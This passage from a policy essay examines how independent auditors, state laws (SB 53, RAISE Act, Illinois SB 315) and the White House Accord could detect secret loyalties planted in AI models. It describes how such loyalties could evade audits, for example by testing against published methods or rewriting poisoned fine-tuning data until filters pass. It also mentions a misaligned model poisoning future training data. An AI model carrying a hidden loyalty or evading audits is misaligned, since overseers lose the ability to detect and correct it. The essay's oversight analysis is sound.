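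A second assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help rival developers. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

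Under these terms, if an executive redacted the evidence of a secret loyalty, the auditor could still publish a worrying conclusion and state that it rested on redacted material. Readers could not check the conclusion, but regulators and the board would know what to ask for.

None of the three METR assessments was meant to find a loyalty that a person had planted. The August risk report itself probably comes closest, because it covers the possibility that a misaligned model might poison future models' training data. An auditor checking for that would look at much the same records as one who suspected an employee of doing it.

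### Is the auditor independent?

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it won't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only powers that Anthropic can take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with accountancy, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

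Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but this doesn't address friendships. For secret loyalties, the power to end evaluators' access is probably a more serious problem. A chief executive who had ordered a secret loyalty could end an audit that was close to discovering it. Ending the audit after such a public promise would be conspicuous, which offers some protection, but the executive could more easily keep the auditors and steer them towards other subjects.

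### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect certain employees who raise concerns. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside parties to assess those risks. The law doesn't require an independent audit, so it gives no auditor a right to see training data or weights.

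SB 53 doesn't mention secret loyalties either, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers them poorly. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and must involve certain kinds of event, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. A model loyal to a foreign government might qualify. If the model is loyal to the developer's chief executive, the company could argue that it has not evaded the developer's control, although it may have evaded the user's. A model that only biases a ministry's purchasing decisions would probably fall outside the definition.

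Two other parts of the law could help indirectly. One requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders, though this guards better against a rogue engineer than against an executive. The other, which protects employees who raise concerns, may matter more, because a colleague who noticed an odd batch of fine-tuning data could be the first person able to report it.

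*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, already resembles SB 53. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. They will also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but a reporting deadline does little about a secret loyalty that nobody has noticed.

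Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Whether those audits could expose a secret loyalty will depend on what auditors check. If they compare a company's conduct with its published framework, they would look for loyalties only if the company had committed to doing so in that framework. They could find evidence the company missed if they also examined its training records.

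| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No yearly audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Companies hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |

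### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) on 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

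The auditors are to assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, according to a Reuters report on the text carried by The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That wording covers a loyalty planted by a foreign agency or a rogue engineer, because the company did not intend it. But if the chief executive ordered the loyalty, the model is working as one of its designers intended. Auditors could avoid this problem by comparing the model with the company's published rules for it, which would be unlikely to include a secret loyalty.

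The board committee could be valuable because an auditor who suspects the chief executive needs someone else to report to, and independent directors are an obvious choice. But the companies have committed only to aim for a first meeting.

Some auditors think the Accord is too lenient on auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers stand to gain from stricter rules because they work in the audit industry, and Desai's firm sells this kind of service.

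A cheap auditor could rely on fixed questions like Lamerton and Roger's, which revealed nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model was loyal to, and truthfully report finding no evidence of a secret loyalty. The report would be more informative if it included the auditor's detection rate on models with known loyalties and false positive rate on models without them.

### Trade secrets and private conversations

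Developers have good reasons not to hand over their data, since its composition is valuable to competitors and it can include users' conversations. The usual answer is to let auditors search the data on the developer's premises or on isolated computers, without letting them take it away. Casper and colleagues, who argued that black-box access was insufficient, also proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards for deeper access.

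This answer seems adequate for a search of fine-tuning data, because the auditor's findings need not reveal much about how the company trains its models. The company could let the auditor publish how many examples it searched, which principals it tested for, and what share of planted test examples it found, without revealing any training conversations.

Privacy measures can make it harder to search training data for secret loyalties. If a developer removes people's names before an audit, the auditor can't count how often each one appears. Software could keep the names of heads of government and large companies, but it would remove the name of an engineer who had made a model loyal to themselves, because the engineer would look like any other private person. If the developer instead replaced each name with its own made-up label, used throughout the dataset, the auditor could still count appearances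 and ask to identify only the labels that appeared suspiciously often.

### Does publishing the methods help attackers?

An attacker who knows exactly how an audit works can test a secretly loyal model against it before anyone else does. This is a problem for the shared tests that Kwon and colleagues want, because an insider could download them too. But if everything were kept secret, outsiders could not tell a good audit from a bad one, and researchers could not improve methods they had never seen.

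Auditors could publish the general method and its error rates but withhold the scenarios, names and planted examples, and change them for each audit. This works better for some methods than others. Knowing that an auditor will compare bids with the names swapped doesn't make the test easy to beat, because a model that never favours its principal in realistic bids is of little use to that principal. But an insider who knows a data filter's exact settings can keep rewriting examples until they pass.

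Models built for practice raise a similar concern. Researchers can release a loyal model and their findings from studying it without explaining how they made it. The hackathon model *sl-organism-a-7b* was released roughly this way, with its loyalty undisclosed. But other researchers then can't easily judge whether such a model resembles anything a real attacker would make.

### What if the government is the principal?

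Governments order audits, but a head of government may also want AI that is secretly loyal to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers heads of state and military officials as possible coup leaders, alongside the heads of AI companies. A government that chose the auditors could pick ones who would overlook a model's secret loyalty to that government. If those auditors could copy the model's weights or change its training data, they could also help the government implant such a loyalty.

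Auditors rarely need to change anything, so companies can give them read-only access. Requiring them to work on site also makes copying harder. Choosing the auditors is more difficult. Under the Accord, companies hire their own, which prevents the government from choosing them but lets a disloyal executive do so. Two auditors, one chosen by the company and one by someone else, would be harder to corrupt than either alone.

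Sending the auditors' findings to more than one part of the government would also help. The task force that agreed on the Accord's dates belongs to the executive branch, and Stan reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend expertise in the legislature, which would let people outside the executive branch read an audit critically. State laws such as Illinois's add audits that the White House does not control.

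Companies and governments can check each other only while their interests differ. If a company's leader and a head of government wanted a model to have the same secret loyalty, neither would have much reason to look for it. The Straits Times notes that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, though this is not evidence that anyone has planted a loyalty.

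Classified systems are the hardest to audit. Military staff already use leading models on classified networks that civilian auditors cannot access. A government could also fine-tune its own copy of a model after the developer's audit had finished, and that audit would cover neither the fine-tuned copy nor the data used to fine-tune it. Legislators could send auditors with security clearance to examine both.
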